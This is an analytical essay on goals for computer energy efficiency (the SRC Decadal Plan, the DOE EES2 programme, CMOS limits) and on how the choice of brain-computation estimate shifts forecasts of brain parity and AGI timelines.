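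Participants in an October 2019 workshop already thought zettascale might be the first milestone that current technology could not reach, according to Semiconductor Research Corporation's *Decadal Plan for Semiconductors* (2020).

Su calculated correctly that efficiency doubling every 2.2 years would reach 38 times Frontier's level in about 2034. But the trend stalled almost immediately after she used it. At that pace, large machines would have reached roughly 2.1×10¹¹ FLOP per joule by late 2026, but El Capitan delivers 6.1×10¹⁰. Even if the old pace resumed now, they would not reach her figure until about 2038. At LineShine's efficiency, a zettascale machine would need 19 gigawatts.

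### The Decadal Plan

The Semiconductor Research Corporation, a consortium through which chip companies fund university research, released its Decadal Plan for Semiconductors in January 2021. The plan's goal is much larger than any company's. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2020) had asked for $750 million a year throughout the decade to find new kinds of computing more than a million times as energy-efficient.

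Victor Zhirnov, the consortium's chief scientist, set out the reasoning in *Decadal Plan for Semiconductors* (2021). He warned that by 2040 computing would need more energy than the world was expected to produce. He described the plan as a statement of what the industry needed and left open how to achieve it. Researchers were to demonstrate the improvement, but he gave no year for when a machine that had it would go on sale.

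Zhirnov divided the problem into the energy per bit and the number of bits that a computation uses. For the first, he wanted to go from 10⁻¹⁶ joules each time a bit changes to 10⁻¹⁸. That is only a hundredfold, so the other factor of 10,000 would have to come from using fewer bit changes. For processors from 1971 to 2019, he found this relation:

**instructions per second = 0.1 × (bit changes per second)^0.64**

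Because the exponent is less than one, faster processors need more bit changes per instruction. Executing ten times as many instructions per second takes about 37 times as many bit changes.

Zhirnov credited the brain with 10¹⁴ instructions per second, from Moravec's 1998 paper, and 10¹⁹ bits per second, from a 1989 article that estimated the information needed for language, deliberate movement and the control of organs and hormones. By his formula, a processor with 10¹⁹ bit changes per second would execute 1.4×10¹¹ instructions per second, about a seven-hundredth of the brain's figure. Zhirnov took this as a sign that a better relation between bit changes and instructions might exist. The evidence is weak, because the instruction estimate is based on image processing in the retina, the bit estimate is based on a different set of tasks, and neither measures how often anything in the brain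 switches.

Zhirnov also used a power of 20 watts for the brain, which works out to 5×10¹² instructions per joule. His slide instead lists 10¹³ MIPS per watt, roughly two million times too high, probably because he wrote MIPS where he meant instructions per second. The same slide lists a conventional processor at about 1,000 MIPS per watt, which is plausible, so the brain appears ten billion times as efficient as the processor instead of the 5,000 times that his own inputs imply.

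By those inputs, a millionfold improvement would take a processor from 10⁹ instructions per joule to 10¹⁵, which is 200 times Zhirnov's figure for the brain. His target for the energy per bit is much closer to the brain's value of 2×10⁻¹⁸ joules (20 watts divided by 10¹⁹ bits per second).

The consortium based a goal for sensors more directly on the brain. According to Semiconductor Research Corporation's *Interim Report for the Decadal Plan for Semiconductors* (2020), the brain receives 8.75 million bits per second from the senses and reduces them to fewer than 100 conscious ones. The goal was a similar reduction in electronics, of 100,000 to one. Sending less data saves energy, but the goal includes no figure for the energy efficiency of computing and no date for matching the brain's.

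The central question was still open two years later, when Zhirnov (2023) asked how to raise the exponent from about two thirds to 0.9 or one, and whether AI, neuromorphic or quantum computing would do it. By then the consortium had begun a second roadmap to work out how to reach the plan's goals.

### The Department of Energy's thousandfold goal

The US Department of Energy announced its own programme, Energy Efficiency Scaling for Two Decades (EES2), on 12 January 2022 (U.S. Department of Energy, 2023). The aim is to double the energy efficiency of microelectronics every two years. Ten doublings give a factor of 1,024, so the department promises a thousandfold gain by 2042. AMD was the first company to sign the programme's pledge, which had 65 signatories from outside the department by August 2024.

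Kaarsberg and Shankar, who led the work on the programme's draft roadmap, arranged it by the kind of energy that engineers would reduce:

- **Near term, energy per instruction.** Designers would match chips more closely to their tasks, as they have with graphics processors for AI, and stack memory and processors to shorten the wires.
- **Medium term, energy per bit.** New devices would switch at lower voltages. One candidate is the tunnel transistor, in which electrons pass through the energy barrier instead of over it. This allows a sharper switch with less leakage. A cut from 0.7 to 0.3 volts would reduce the switching energy more than fivefold.
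- **Long term, energy per application.** Programmers and chip designers would work together on everything from materials to software. For example, they would choose algorithms that don't need high precision.

The roadmap covers 55 technologies, and Kaarsberg and Shankar write that none of them would be enough alone. They wanted to give developers something to beat, an effort they compared to the space race, and they insist that the roadmap is not a forecast. It contains little about the brain. The executive summary mentions human brains and dragonflies as inspiration for algorithms but gives no figure for either.

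The Department of Energy planned to assess progress every two years and set up a facility to test the efficiency of competing chips. News from the programme since then has mostly been about pledges and plans. At a signing ceremony in June 2025, a director at Idaho National Laboratory supported a thousandfold gain "over the next two decades", according to SLAC's *EES2 Pledge Signing Ceremony Program* (2025). Counting two decades from the ceremony, three years into the programme, would move the deadline to 2045. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Basic Research Needs in Energy-Efficient Computing for Science* (2026) set five research priorities, again for the next two decades. EES2 (2026) then announced a meeting at Stanford on 22 September 2026 on the "Next 1000X of Compute Efficiency", with another pledge signing.

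Existing records allow a rough check on progress. The schedule required efficiency to rise about 4.6-fold between June 2022 and November 2026, but the best 64-bit supercomputer improved by 17%. In 16-bit arithmetic, NVIDIA's B200 of 2024 is 1.4 times as efficient as its H100 of 2022, but the schedule required it to be twice as efficient.

AI chips are on schedule only if gains from lower precision count. The H100 peaks at 2.8×10¹² operations per joule at 8 bits, and Rubin reaches about 1.3×10¹³ at 4 bits, which is 4.6 times as many after four years. Counting these gains is probably consistent with the roadmap, which lists lower precision among its methods. But lower precision can't keep the programme on schedule for another 16 years, because few bits are left to remove.

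### What a thousandfold gain would reach

The department's goal doesn't specify a starting value, so the target for 2042 depends on which 2022 machine is used as the baseline. The Frontier test system performed 6.3×10¹⁰ 64-bit FLOP per joule in June 2022, and a thousandfold gain would bring that to 6.3×10¹³ in 2042. The H100's 16-bit peak of 1.4×10¹² FLOP per joule would become 1.4×10¹⁵.

The table shows when each would match several estimates of the brain's energy efficiency if efficiency doubled every two years from 2022. The estimates from Moravec, Carlsmith and Kurzweil assume the brain uses 20 watts. Merkle and Mead estimated the energy per operation directly.

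| Source of brain figure | Operations per joule | 64-bit supercomputers | 16-bit AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | 5×10¹² | 2035 | 2026 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | 5×10¹³ | 2041 | 2032 |
| Merkle, 1989 | 2×10¹⁴ | After 2042 | 2036 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 5×10¹⁴ | After 2042 | 2039 |
| Mead, 1990 | 10¹⁶ | After 2042 | After 2042 |

One of these dates has already arrived, and a leading chip should now perform 5×10¹² 16-bit operations per joule, but the B200 performs 2×10¹². The supercomputer dates are slipping too. If 64-bit efficiency doubled every two years from late 2026, starting at KAIROS's value, the thousandfold gain would come in about 2046.

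### How much further conventional chips can go

A thousandfold gain may also be more than CMOS, the transistor technology used in nearly all processors, can provide. In 2023 Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI estimated its maximum efficiency in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. They added up the energy a chip needs to switch its transistors, charge its wires and make up for leakage, and arrived at a limit of 4.7×10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of processors at the time.

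The estimate is a geometric mean over uncertain inputs and could be wrong by a large factor. A 200-fold gain also implies that processors in 2023 performed about 2.3×10¹³ 4-bit operations per joule, more than the 4-bit peak of leading chips even now. Ho and colleagues would get this figure if they took the H100's 16-bit rate and assumed that a 4-bit operation uses a sixteenth of the energy. Measured from the actual 4-bit peak of about 10¹³ operations per joule, the estimate leaves room for a 470-fold improvement.

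At the limit, a 20-watt chip would perform 9×10¹⁶ 4-bit operations per second, enough for every brain figure in the table except Mead's. At 16 bits, with the same factor of 16, the limit falls to about 3×10¹⁴ operations per joule. The chip would still pass Merkle's figure but not Kurzweil's, and it would fall short of the thousandfold goal by a factor of almost five. At one doubling every two years, a 200-fold gain takes 15 years, so CMOS would reach the limit in the late 2030s, shortly before the department's deadline.

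*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*, a review from April 2026, cites the same paper to support a minimum of about 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, which AI chips already reach at 4 bits. Ho and colleagues' limit works out to 2×10⁻¹⁶ joules, almost 500 times lower.

The review compares technologies that might follow CMOS. It forecasts that designs combining digital circuits with analog or neuromorphic ones will become 10 to 100 times as efficient over the next 10 to 20 years, using processes that chip factories could adopt. It forecasts gains of 10⁴ to 10⁶ from fault-tolerant quantum computers, but only for narrow classes of problems and not before the second half of the century.

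Both ranges are relative to a "28-nanometre" process from 2020. Leading factories were well past that generation by then, and IBM had used it for TrueNorth in 2014. A tenfold gain over 28-nanometre circuits may therefore be a small gain over a current AI chip. Even without adjusting for the older baseline, a 100-fold gain in 20 years means one doubling every three years, which is slower than the department's schedule.

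The review ends with a discussion of the brain, which it describes as having 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and using 25 watts. It calls the brain a useful benchmark but "not a strict target", because a machine with as many synapses and the same power use might not be able to do what a brain does.

### Near-term targets and long-range promises

The goals look very different once they are all in the same unit, the time in which efficiency would have had to double.

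| Goal | Gain required | Doubling time required | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exascale on 20 megawatts by 2015 | 140-fold from 2007 | 1.1 years | Met in 2022 |
| Exascale by 2020 | 20-fold from 2014 | 1.4 years | Met in 2022 |
| AMD notebook processors by 2020 | 25-fold from 2014 | 1.3 years | Met, 31.7-fold |
| AMD AI and scientific processors by 2025 | 30-fold from 2020 | 1.0 years | Met, 38-fold |
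| AMD zettascale projection, about 2035 | 38-fold from 2022 | 2.2 years | Behind schedule |
| Department of Energy by 2042 | 1,000-fold from 2022 | 2 years | Behind at fixed precision |
| Decadal Plan | 1,000,000-fold | No deadline | No date to score |

AMD met the most demanding schedule in the table, while supercomputers have fallen behind schedules that required improvement half as fast. AMD had the advantages of choosing what to measure and setting goals only four to six years ahead, when its engineers probably had some of the chips in development. It could also move work to lower-precision arithmetic, whereas the exascale planners had to deliver 64-bit arithmetic within a fixed power budget. Supercomputer efficiency doubled every two years from the first Green500 leader in 2007 to Frontier.

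The Department of Energy has promised to keep up that pace until 2042. This was a realistic choice in January 2022, when Frontier was about to confirm the trend, but the trend slowed within months. The Decadal Plan is more ambitious. At one doubling every two years, the millionfold gain it calls for would take 40 years, until about 2061.

The people behind the long-range goals had reasons to aim high. Zhirnov wanted to put "a stake in the ground" for university researchers, and the industry was asking Congress to triple federal funding for chip research. No one will lose a contract if efficiency has risen only 200-fold by 2042, whereas AMD had to publish a figure in 2020 and another in 2025. If the planned test facility measured chips at the same precision every two years, progress toward the department's goal could also be checked long before the deadline.

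## How the figure chosen for the brain sets the date

Estimates of the brain's operations per second differ so much that choosing a different one can move the forecast date of parity by more than thirty years, even with the same assumptions about hardware. DARPA's exascale target was met seven years late, which is a small error by the standards of brain forecasts.

### One hardware record, seven brain figures

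The table compares each brain figure, divided by 20 watts, with three values for late 2026: KAIROS's measured 64-bit efficiency (7.3×10¹⁰ operations per joule) and the dense peaks of leading chips at 16 bits (2×10¹²) and 4 bits (10¹³). Future dates assume that efficiency doubles every two years from late 2026.

Four of the estimates come from *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008). In it, Anders Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how much computing it would take to simulate a brain at several levels of detail.

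| Operations per second | Who uses this figure | Operations per joule | 64-bit, measured | 16-bit peak | 4-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | Moravec, 1988 | 5×10¹¹ | 2032 | Reached in 2020 | Reached by 2019 |
| 10¹⁴ | Moravec, 1998 | 5×10¹² | 2039 | 2029 | Reached in 2024 |
| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith, 2020; Sandberg and Bostrom, groups of neurons | 5×10¹³ | 2045† | 2036 | 2031 |
| 10¹⁶ | Kurzweil, 2005 | 5×10¹⁴ | 2052† | 2042† | 2038 |
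| 10¹⁸ | NIST, 2023; Sandberg and Bostrom, single neurons | 5×10¹⁶ | 2065† | 2056† | 2051† |
| 10²² | Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical currents | 5×10²⁰ | None | None | None |
| 10²⁵ | Sandberg and Bostrom, cell chemistry | 5×10²³ | None | None | None |

A dagger marks dates that would require chips to beat the CMOS limit that Ho and colleagues estimated, assuming that energy per operation rises with the square of the number of bits. The last two rows have no dates because an ordinary computer running on 20 watts would reach a physical limit first.

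At 4-bit precision, hardware passed Moravec's 1988 figure of 10¹³ operations per second by 2019 and would reach NIST's figure of 10¹⁸ in 2051. Going from the lower figure to the higher one takes almost 17 doublings, or more than 30 years. By comparison, changing the reference value for hardware moves a date by at most 14 years, and assuming the brain uses 10 watts instead of 40 moves it by only four.

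A doubling time of two years fits the record of AI chips fairly well. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) found that the energy NVIDIA's data-centre chips use per 16-bit FLOP fell by 31% a year between 2016 and 2024, or by half every 1.9 years. Progress slowed towards the end, with energy use halving every 2.6 years over the last four years of that period.

The energy efficiency of supercomputers has improved more slowly. At the Green500's long-run pace of one doubling every 2.3 years, 64-bit computing would match the brain's efficiency, using Carlsmith's figure, in about 2048 instead of 2045.

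### How Carlsmith reached 10¹⁵

Carlsmith wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know when AI systems might be able to do what people do. He consulted more than 30 experts. He compares his search for a sufficient amount of computing to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is steel. An engineer can work out how many bricks would do the same job as the steel bridge, even though it makes little sense to ask how many are "equivalent" to it.

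He relied most on a count of the signals that cross synapses:

**10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 signal per second = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second**

The low count gives 10¹³ FLOP per second if each signal takes one FLOP to process, and the high count gives 10¹⁷ if each takes 100. Carlsmith considers this whole range plausible. Allowing 100 FLOPs per signal could cover more complicated processing in the receiving neuron. He thinks the range probably includes enough for learning too, partly because learning happens more slowly than signalling, but he calls it a significant source of uncertainty.

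Carlsmith assumes lower firing rates than most earlier forecasters did. Merkle and Mead assumed ten impulses per second, and Kurzweil's formula used 200. The lower rates fit better with the brain's energy supply. Sandberg cites an estimate that neurons firing more than 3.1 times a second on average would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Even with 10¹⁵ synapses, that rate gives only about 3×10¹⁵ signals per second. A forecaster who puts the brain at 10¹⁶ operations per second or more therefore has to justify counting each signal as several operations.

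Carlsmith also checked the range against computer vision. The program EfficientNet-B2 sorts a photograph into one of 1,000 categories using about 10⁹ FLOPs. People recognise about ten images a second, so the program would need 10¹⁰ FLOP per second to keep up. As a middle guess, he supposes this task occupies 1% of the visual cortex and that fully matching people at it would take 100 times as much computing. The visual cortex has 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons, so the whole brain would need 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. He calls two of these inputs "very made-up", and the result is at best a sign that his main range isn't far too low.

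Carlsmith's best guess is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, but he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures, and that it is easier to show that some amount of computing is enough than that it is necessary. He thinks there is an under 10% chance that the brain's tasks need more than 10²¹ FLOP per second.

His plausible range still gives dates decades apart. At 4 bits, chips had passed its low end by 2019 and would reach its high end in about 2044.

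### Why simulating a neuron costs more than reproducing its function

Carlsmith argues that a process inside a neuron can affect what the brain does only if it changes the signals that the neuron sends to other cells, so a model that gets those signals right can leave out much of the rest. Similarly, an engineer can predict what a pocket calculator will display by doing the same sums, without simulating the voltage on each transistor.

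Two well-known neuron models show how much computation this can save. The Hodgkin-Huxley model calculates the electrical currents through the cell's membrane, which Sandberg says takes about 1,200 FLOPs per simulated millisecond. A model by Eugene Izhikevich reproduces the pattern of firing without calculating those currents, and needs only 13 FLOPs. The next table scales both up to a brain with 10¹¹ neurons and 8,000 synapses per neuron.

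| Model | What it simulates | FLOP per second for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich | Each neuron as one unit | 1.3×10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | Each neuron as one unit | 1.2×10¹⁷ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | Each synapse as a separate unit | 10²¹ |

The last model needs about 740,000 times as much computing as the first. If efficiency doubles every two years, using the last model instead of the first moves the forecast date of parity back by 39 years.

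Sandberg and Bostrom's levels follow the same pattern. The simplest in their table models each group of neurons as a unit, the next models the firing of single neurons, and the higher ones add the currents within each cell and then its chemistry. Copying a particular person's brain may require this detail, because a small omission could change how the copy behaves. A machine that only has to do the same tasks probably doesn't need it, although neuroscientists can't yet say which details are safe to leave out.

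At the most detailed levels, an ordinary computer could never match the brain on 20 watts. Erasing one bit at body temperature releases at least 3×10⁻²¹ joules of heat, so 20 watts allows at most 7×10²¹ erasures per second. A simulation at 10²² FLOP per second would exceed that even if each FLOP erased only one bit, and real FLOPs erase many. Carlsmith estimates that the limit is about 10²¹ FLOP per second for 8-bit arithmetic and about 10¹⁹ for multipliers of the current design. (Sandberg's limit of 1.6×10²² erasures is 2.3 times too high, apparently because he used the base-10 logarithm of 2 instead of the natural one.)

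The brain doesn't break this limit, because its currents flow without being calculated, while a computer simulating the brain has to calculate each one.

### NIST's exaflop brain

NIST's *Brain-Inspired Computing Can Help Us Create Faster, More Energy-Efficient Devices* puts the brain at the equivalent of 10¹⁸ operations per second on 20 watts, which would make it a million times as efficient as the Frontier supercomputer. When a reader asked how anyone had measured this, Advait Madhavan, who wrote the article, pointed to an appendix of Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap that lists other researchers' estimates. He described them as back-of-the-envelope calculations "in the 10^15 to 10^18 ballpark".

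The article uses the top of that range, 10¹⁸. At the bottom, the brain would be only 1,000 times as efficient as Frontier. But Sandberg reports that the median of the estimates collected by AI Impacts, a research project on AI forecasting, was also 10¹⁸.

The comparison with Frontier makes the gap look even larger, because Frontier's exaflop is in 64-bit arithmetic, while Madhavan describes the brain as a sea of low-precision neurons. Leading chips could perform 10¹⁸ 4-bit operations per second on about 100 kilowatts, which is 5,000 times the brain's power, compared with a million times for Frontier.

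*AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* also gives the brain 10¹⁸ operations per second, or 4×10¹⁶ per joule, in a table that includes everything from 64-bit to one-bit arithmetic. One entry is BinarEye, a 2018 research chip that performed 2.5×10¹⁴ one-bit operations per joule. By Carlsmith's figure for the brain, the chip was five times as efficient. But it performed only 3×10¹¹ of these operations per second, and few people would accept a one-bit operation as equivalent to a synaptic signal.

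### Counting signals instead of operations

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* tries to avoid the problem of defining an operation by measuring how fast computers and brains pass messages, in traversed edges per second (TEPS). The unit comes from Graph500, a supercomputer benchmark that builds a huge random network of points joined by links, called edges. The computer starts at one point and follows edges outwards until it has found every point it can reach. Most of the work is fetching data from memory or from other processors, so the score mainly reflects communication.

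For the brain, AI Impacts treats each synapse as a link and each signal that crosses it as one traversal:

**1.8 to 3.2×10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 to 2 signals per second = 0.18 to 6.4×10¹⁴ TEPS**

This is almost the same count as Carlsmith's, except that on the computer's side the benchmark includes the work of delivering each message. AI Impacts assumes that a traversal carries about as much information as a nerve signal. It also assumes it matters little that the benchmark's points average 32 links each while neurons have thousands.

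IBM's Sequoia, the best computer in November 2014, scored 2.3×10¹³ TEPS, slightly above the low estimate for the brain. AI Impacts calculated that matching the brain would cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour at the prices of the time. It guessed that TEPS per dollar would grow tenfold every four years, which would bring the cost below $100 an hour in seven to fourteen years, or between 2022 and 2029 counting from the estimate's publication in 2015.

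Computers have since become much faster at this task, but not nearly as cheap as AI Impacts expected. In late 2025, NVIDIA took first place on the Graph500 list with 4.1×10¹⁴ TEPS, using 8,192 of its H100 chips. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, the chips cost about $16,000 an hour, or 4 cents an hour for each billion TEPS, compared with the 26 cents AI Impacts used. The cost therefore fell about 6.5-fold in a decade, while the forecast required it to fall roughly 400-fold.

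At that price, matching the brain costs between $720 and $26,000 an hour. The early date of 2022 has passed, and even the low estimate is about seven times the forecast's $100. For the high estimate to reach $100 by 2029, the price would have to fall another 256-fold. The rental price is an assumption, but no realistic value would make the forecast correct.

The same run gives a rough value for energy efficiency. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the chips performed about 7×10⁷ traversals per joule. Sequoia, which drew 7.9 megawatts, performed 3×10⁶ per joule. Efficiency on this benchmark has therefore doubled about every 2.4 years, a rate similar to that of other measures of supercomputers.

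Estimates for the brain range from 9×10¹¹ to 3.2×10¹³ signals per joule, at least 12,000 times the figure for the H100s. If computers' efficiency doubles every two years, they will match the brain between about 2053 and 2063. But if each signal is counted as one 4-bit operation instead, leading chips are already well past the low estimate and within about a factor of three of the high one. The two comparisons differ so much because moving a message across a large machine takes more than 100,000 times as much energy as a 4-bit operation.

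The random network is an especially hard test because its links can lead anywhere in the machine, whereas most of the brain's connections are short. Intel's Hala Point, which keeps its synapses next to its neurons, performs about 2,000 times as many synaptic operations per joule as the H100s performed traversals. By Hala Point's figures, the gap to the brain is between 6-fold and 210-fold. So counting signals removes uncertainty about the number of operations per signal, but adds uncertainty about how far each signal has to travel.

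### Any answer you want

Sandberg's remark that assuming a brain figure "will give you any answer you want" is almost literally true. He mentions people who think only the brain's conscious bandwidth, perhaps 40 bits per second, matters. At 20 watts, that is 2 bits per joule, and by Moravec's measure the KA-10 of the 1970s was already 400 times as efficient. In a 2009 post, Sandberg himself used 10²² to 10²⁵ FLOP per second "just to be on the safe side", which puts parity out of reach for ordinary computers.

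Some figures for the brain's computing are much better supported than others. The brain's energy supply limits how often neurons can fire, and working programs give some idea of how much computing a task needs. Sandberg uses the second kind of evidence, pointing out that graphics processors could already recognise speech fairly well. If Krauss's implied figure for the brain were right, they would be doing it with about 10⁻¹¹ of a brain's computing, which seems far too little.

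Evidence of this kind makes the most extreme figures implausible, but it doesn't determine a date. Even Carlsmith's serious attempt to narrow the estimates leaves a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, which is a factor of 10,000, or more than 13 doublings.

Sandberg's second objection is that a machine may not need to compute as much as the brain to do the same work. This would apply even if the figure for the brain were exact. Sorting a thousand items takes a person about an hour and a computer microseconds, because the computer works on a compact representation of the list. Machines passed the brain's efficiency at tasks like this long ago, and at other tasks they may never need to perform as many operations as the brain does.

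### Yudkowsky's argument from 20 watts

Eliezer Yudkowsky went further in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a 2021 dialogue in which he argues with imagined versions of Moravec and other forecasters about when to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of things people can do. He argues that matching the brain's operations per second is no better a guide to when AGI will arrive than being able to supply a computer with 20 watts, the power a brain uses. Everyone agrees that the 20-watt test is absurd, because computers and brains use energy in such different ways, and Yudkowsky argues that they also use computation in very different ways.

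In his view, the computing needed for AGI falls as people learn more about how to build it. A forecaster can plot how much hardware will be available but not how much will be required, and so can't tell when the available hardware will be enough.

The dialogue is partly unfair to Moravec. It has him predicting strong AI for about 2010, but in *Mind Children* he gave that date for a supercomputer with enough speed. The argument doesn't depend on what Moravec predicted, and it applies even more strongly to efficiency, because a company can run an AI system on as many watts as it is willing to pay for.

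Defenders of brain-based forecasts can reply that operations are a better basis than watts for comparing computers with brains. The brain shows that some amount of computing is enough for intelligence, and engineers with foresight might reasonably hope to need no more than evolution did. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy based a forecast on this idea, using Carlsmith's work on the brain to estimate how much computing it would take to train an AGI. Her central date was in the 2050s.

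Scott Alexander reviewed that forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He found that Cotra had been nearly right about spending and the price of computing. Her main error was underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. She assumed they would become 30% more efficient in their use of computing each year, while later data suggested 200%. Because of this and smaller errors, she forecast that effective computing would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. With the corrected growth rates, a later version of the model gives 2030.

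The record so far partly supports both sides. Yudkowsky was right that knowledge could lower the hardware requirement quickly enough to make a forecast date wrong. But progress has been smoother and easier to measure than he expected, and Alexander doesn't see the kind of paradigm change that Yudkowsky thought would make models like Cotra's useless. AGI hasn't arrived, so nobody can yet say whether Cotra's brain-based estimate of the computing it requires was correct.

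Cotra's model also shows why an error in the brain figure moves a forecast of AI less than a forecast of efficiency. If effective computing grows 10.7-fold a year, a tenfold error in the brain figure moves the date by about one year. If efficiency doubles every two years, the same error moves it by almost seven. AI developers can make up for a high requirement with more chips, more electricity and better algorithms, none of which count towards a parity date.

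### Cannell's case that efficiency matters

Jacob Cannell argued in 2022 that we can learn something about AI from the brain's efficiency. He estimated that the brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ multiplications and additions per second, at low to medium precision, on about 10 watts. He concluded from the physics of wires and analog circuits that this is within about a factor of ten of the best any device of its size could do.

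Cannell concluded that machines as capable as people would become practical only when ordinary chips were close to their limits, and that engineers would have to make them more like brains. Cannell also concluded that hardware would have little room to improve after that. If the brain were instead a million times less efficient than physics allows, AI systems that matched it could then become far more capable through better hardware alone.

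Critics replied that energy is cheap: an aircraft uses more energy per mile than a bird, but airlines can buy fuel. Cannell's own numbers support them. He thought that a thousand graphics processors could run a thousand brain-sized networks on about a kilowatt each, 100 times the brain's power, if anyone knew how to train them. Electricity for each network would cost about $2,000 a year. He agreed that an energy gap of 100-fold or 1,000-fold wouldn't stop anyone, but that a billionfold gap would.

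The figure chosen for the brain determines which of these situations we are in. The table shows the cost of the electricity needed to run a brain's worth of computing for a year on late-2026 hardware, at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The calculation uses the chips' peak computing speeds and leaves out cooling.

| Operations per second | 4-bit peak | 16-bit peak | 64-bit, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
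| 10¹⁴ | $13 | $66 | $1,800 |
| 10¹⁵ | $130 | $660 | $18,000 |
| 10¹⁶ | $1,300 | $6,600 | $180,000 |
| 10¹⁸ | $130,000 | $660,000 | $18 million |

If the figure for the brain is 10¹⁶ or lower, the electricity AI chips need to match it costs less than most salaries in rich countries, even though the brain is still up to 250 times as efficient. A company with the right software therefore wouldn't wait for chips to become as efficient as the brain. At 10¹⁸, the cost of electricity would limit which jobs were worth giving to a machine, so efficiency would matter a good deal.

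AI companies haven't waited for computers to match the brain's energy efficiency. The largest known AI data centres have combined computing power equivalent to 15.8 million H100s, according to an Epoch AI count reported by ITPro. One H100 performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit FLOP per second, Carlsmith's figure for a whole brain, but uses 35 times as much power as the brain. While companies were buying these chips, AI systems went from doing tasks that take people seconds to doing tasks that take them hours, according to Alexander.

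Cannell's other conclusion, about how much chips can still improve, holds up better. Leading chips could become about 470 times as efficient at 4 bits before they reached Ho and colleagues' estimate of the CMOS limit. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, chips could eventually become 94 times as efficient as the brain. At 10¹⁶ they could become nine times as efficient, and at 10¹⁸ they would reach only about a tenth of its efficiency.
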